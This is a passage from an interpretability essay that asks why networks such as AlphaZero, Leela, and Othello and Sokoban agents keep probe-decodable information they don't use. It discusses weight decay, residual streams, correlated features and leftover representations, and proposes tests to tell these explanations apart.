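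Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, prove that each training step in a linear network shrinks the first-layer weights on an irrelevant input in proportion to how strongly later layers still respond to it. If the later layers stop responding before those weights reach zero, the shrinking stops and the first layer still carries the input. For simple networks that keep each input in its own channel, the probability that full-batch gradient descent removes every irrelevant input at the first layer is below 1 / depthᵏ, where k is the number of irrelevant inputs. With two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, that is less than 1 in 1,000.

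#### Weight decay and noise

Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training restores weights that reduce the loss, but nothing restores b. If decay removes 0.01% per step, b falls from 0.87 to 0.32 after 10,000 steps and to 0.00004 after 100,000. Beneventano and colleagues prove that weight decay shrinks the first layer's weights on irrelevant inputs exponentially fast.

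The pawn count stays decodable for a while after the weight starts to shrink, because a probe can compensate with a larger weight of its own. If the stored count has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probe's r² starts at 0.99, is still 0.91 after 10,000 steps, and falls to 0.16 after 30,000. A network whose training stopped early could therefore still appear to track pawns.

Training on small random batches has a similar effect, since the noise between batches keeps shrinking irrelevant weights after the loss has stopped falling. The proofs cover linear networks. In networks that set negative totals to zero, as AlphaZero does, some irrelevant weights can grow. The starting weights also matter in more realistic networks. *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2020) found that networks with small initial weights suppressed uninformative inputs by a factor of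 about the square root of the number of training examples, or roughly 100 for 10,000 examples. According to *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which includes the same work, networks with large initial weights did not suppress them.

#### The residual stream

A residual stream makes unused information harder to delete. In a plain network, a layer passes on c times the pawn count, and weight decay pulls c towards 0. With c = 0.5 at each of ten layers, about a thousandth of the signal survives. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to what it received, so it passes on (1 + c) times the pawn count. Weight decay still pulls c towards 0, but this now preserves the count, since deleting it would need c = −1. Decay can still weaken the weights that first wrote the count into the stream, unless those weights also carry something useful.

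Some networks do delete information. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer language model in which later attention heads remove what an earlier head wrote. The paper attributes this to many components sharing a limited number of dimensions, so that clearing old content makes room. Unused content can also disturb the signals that share its directions. In *Hidden, Not Deleted* (2026), Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri trained a small autoencoder with a loss that left out one output. Training sometimes weakened that output's signal anyway, because it interfered with the others.

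If unused information survives because storing it costs nothing, then narrower networks should hold less of it. The next experiments support this.

### The concept accompanies something useful

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built training sets that each held one property constant, so that it couldn't help with the decision. Either the main verb was always in the past tense, the subject was always singular, or the object was always singular. They then probed for that property in the resulting model and in one trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The table gives probe accuracy for a model that reads each sentence in both directions and averages the results. Guessing scores 50%.

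| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained, property constant | Word vectors from scratch, property varied | From scratch, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding a property constant in training made almost no difference. Whether the word vectors came from earlier training on other text made a large one. The models had to keep track of which words a sentence contained, and the pretrained vectors for past-tense verbs presumably resemble one another. A probe can then read the tense from the verb, even for verbs missing from its own training data, as the researchers required. (Their probes had a hidden layer, so they could detect somewhat more than the linear probes in most game studies.)

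Correlation can't be the whole explanation. In a further experiment, the models had to report whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c, which had no relation to the answer, at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. When they reduced the model's width in steps from 600 activations to 10, the probe did worse while accuracy on the task stayed about the same. This would be expected if the c came in with the input and a wide model had room to keep it.

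If a layer stores only a useful quantity u, a linear probe can still predict a concept that correlates with u. The best such probe reaches r² = ρ², where ρ is the correlation. For example, if Stockfish's total score had a correlation of 0.87 with AlphaZero's own evaluation, a probe could reach an r² of 0.76 from that evaluation alone, about what probes for the score reached.

#### Which irrelevant features training suppresses

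Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained standard image networks to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour. In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. Training on one feature made it easier to decode and partly suppressed the other two, which could still be decoded with above-chance accuracy. The networks were trained with weight decay, which may explain some of the suppression.

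The researchers expected a feature that correlated with the target to become easier to decode as the correlation rose. It stayed about as suppressed as before until the two features matched in 90% of images, when it became slightly easier to decode than in the untrained network. The ρ² argument may explain this. A probe that predicts the correlated feature from the target alone is right about as often as the two match. It is more accurate than a probe that uses the feature's own remaining trace only when the match rate is very high. If so, the probe's accuracy rose because it could use the target, and the network encoded the correlated feature no better than before.

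Another experiment used strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy feature, which one linear layer can extract, and the second half contained a difficult one, which requires the same kind of non-linear combination as the queen advantage. Probes on the last hidden layer could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it did not predict the label at all. They could decode the difficult feature reliably only when separate tests showed that the network relied on it, and non-linear probes did little better. Individual input digits from an irrelevant half were still decodable with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept the digits without combining them into the difficult feature.

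This suggests that in games, a concept close to the input can stay decodable even if the network doesn't use it, whereas a concept that takes several steps to compute probably appears because the network uses it or something close to it. That is another reason to think that Leela uses its encoding of its own move after next. The rule isn't strict, since probes did about as well for the knight-pair advantage in a Stockfish network that had trained without any examples of it. A large network computes many non-linear combinations for other purposes, and a probe may be able to assemble the concept from those.

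### The network used it at an earlier layer

Information can also stay in a layer after the network has finished using it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) shows this in small transformers that sort lists. It treats the residual stream as a sum of five parts: the original input, and the results of attention and of further processing in each of two layers. When the researchers subtracted the first attention result from the stream after the next step had read it, the models still sorted correctly. In 12 models, they could also subtract the result of the first layer's further processing once the second layer had read it. In five other models, the final output still depended on that result.

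Subtracting a result from the residual stream can show when the network stops using it. The output should change if the experimenter subtracts the result before the next step reads it, but not if they subtract it afterwards. Until it is subtracted, a probe can decode the result at every later layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the residual stream grows exponentially in size from layer to layer in several language models, so old content becomes a smaller share of it. A probe can make up for much of that with larger weights. The board state that can still be decoded in the last layers of chess and Othello models is probably left over from earlier steps in this way.

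#### Counting objects

The vision network in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* seems to carry unused information for a somewhat different reason. The network divides an image into patches and keeps separate activations for each patch, along with an extra set, called the CLS token, that collects information from the patches and feeds the output. It learned to count from 1 to 10 black squares and rectangles without error.

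The experiment used an image of two objects, A and B, and a copy without B. Patching A's middle-layer activations from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. A looked the same in both images, so its activations from the two-object run must have contained information about the total. The table shows the patching results alongside the accuracy of linear probes for the count.

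| Activations | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches | Weakly decodable, affect the answer | Over 90% decodable, no effect |
| CLS token | Over 90% decodable, no effect | Determines the answer |

The probes took 768 activations as input and had only 750 training images, so by Cover's theorem they could probably have fitted any yes-or-no labeling of those images. The scores are meaningful only because they come from the 250 images held back for testing.

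The probe doesn't find an accurate count in the object patches until about the time when the CLS token stops taking in information from them, so the accurate count in the final patches can't simply be a leftover. It probably appears because a transformer applies the same weights at every patch and at the CLS token. The last layers therefore perform the same operations on the patches that complete the count for the output, even though nothing uses the result there. An unused copy can be a by-product of weights that are useful elsewhere. The same could happen in Leela, which applies the same weights to all 64 squares of the chessboard, while its policy head scores a move from only two of them.

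The middle layers show the opposite mismatch, where the network uses information that a linear probe barely detects. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that a feature must be linearly readable if later parts of the network read it through a linear step. When a small transformer's linear output was replaced with a non-linear one, the network solved its arithmetic task about 95% of the time, but a linear probe recovered the answer only about 20% of the time. In the counting network, later layers might read the patches non-linearly, or each patch might hold only part of the count. The second possibility fits the results of a harder test, in which only one of four objects was left in the image. Moving in the activations of up to three objects from the full image raised the network's answer but never restored it to 4.

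Replacing one set of activations at a time also leaves copies of the information elsewhere in the network. By the final layers, background patches of the image contained the count too, so if replacing the activations for one object patch has no effect, the network may still be using the count from other patches. The researchers checked 20 image pairs and call their account of how the count moves through the network preliminary.

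### The network uses it outside the test

A concept that has no effect in one experiment may matter for another output. AlphaZero's policy and value heads share the same layers, so training keeps information in those layers that only one head needs. The Sokoban agent's estimate of its remaining points is an obvious example. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) shows how to test for this. It covers 63 properties of electrical brain recordings in 15 combinations of model and task, and reports how often a probe could decode each property and how often erasing it with LEACE harmed the model. Most of the 15 properties with the largest effects mattered in all five tasks, so the choice of task probably matters more for properties with smaller effects.

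Rare inputs cause a similar problem, as with Leela Zero's ladder channel. Suppose a concept changes the log odds of the right move by 2, but only in 1% of positions. Its average effect over all positions is 0.02, which few experiments could distinguish from zero. Leela Chess Zero's encoding of the opponent's replies may likewise be useful only when that side is to move.

A network can also carry a signal that is too weak to affect the output. In the autoencoder that Samanta and colleagues studied, an output had stopped detecting its target, but changing one constant restored part of the detection because the weak signal was still there. Edits can be too weak in the same way. If x starts at 1, an output of max(0, x − 3) stays at 0 unless an edit raises x by more than 2. Experimenters should therefore try several edit strengths and check that the larger ones keep activations within their real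 range.

Finally, the concept may have been useful earlier in training. Ravichander and colleagues' models used word vectors pretrained on a different task, and most of the tense information the probes detected came from those vectors. Word frequency in the Pythia models could be a similar remnant, since it stayed decodable after the predictions had moved away from it. An experimenter could test this by erasing the concept from copies of the network saved at different points in training. Erasing a remnant should have an effect in the early copies that fades in the later ones.

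### Which explanation fits which game result

No single explanation accounts for all the game results. The table below matches results to explanations, but most of these matches are still guesses. The last column gives an experiment that could prove each match wrong.

| Decodable concept | Most likely explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Five pawns on dark squares, Stockfish | The input contains it | Probes do far worse on an untrained network, and erasing it changes the evaluation |
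| Stockfish's total score, AlphaZero | It correlates with AlphaZero's own evaluation | A probe still works among positions to which AlphaZero gives the same value |
| Favoured corner in random games, Othello | It follows from where the discs are | A probe still works when every corner has the same number of discs |
| Next box, Sokoban | It summarises the plan | The agent keeps to the old box after the two boxes' plans are swapped |
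| Board squares at the last layers, Othello and chess transcripts | The network used them earlier | Subtracting the board after the middle layers changes the moves |
| Opponent's replies, Leela | The network needs them for other positions or uses them indirectly | The encoding has nothing in common with the one for the same moves when that side is to play |
| Imbalance, AlphaZero | Another output may use it | Erasing it changes neither the move probabilities nor the value, even in positions with unusual material |

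It makes sense to start with the experiments that take the least work. Probing an untrained network can identify concepts that come straight from the input. Comparing matched positions also requires no intervention, and shows whether the probe depends on something correlated with the concept. It is worth editing each layer in turn, and measuring several outputs on positions where the concept should matter, only after these two checks.

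The idea that unused information persists because training does not reward deleting it needs a different kind of test, since it explains why information stays and not how it arrived. Researchers could retrain the same network at several widths and with more or less weight decay. If a concept became undecodable while the network played as well as before, the original network had probably kept it only because it had spare capacity. Hex agents would be a good place to start because they take little compute to train. If a narrower agent played just as well, and bridges could still be decoded from its activations but dead cells could not, that would be much better evidence that the agent never needed dead cells than the fact that it fills them in won positions.
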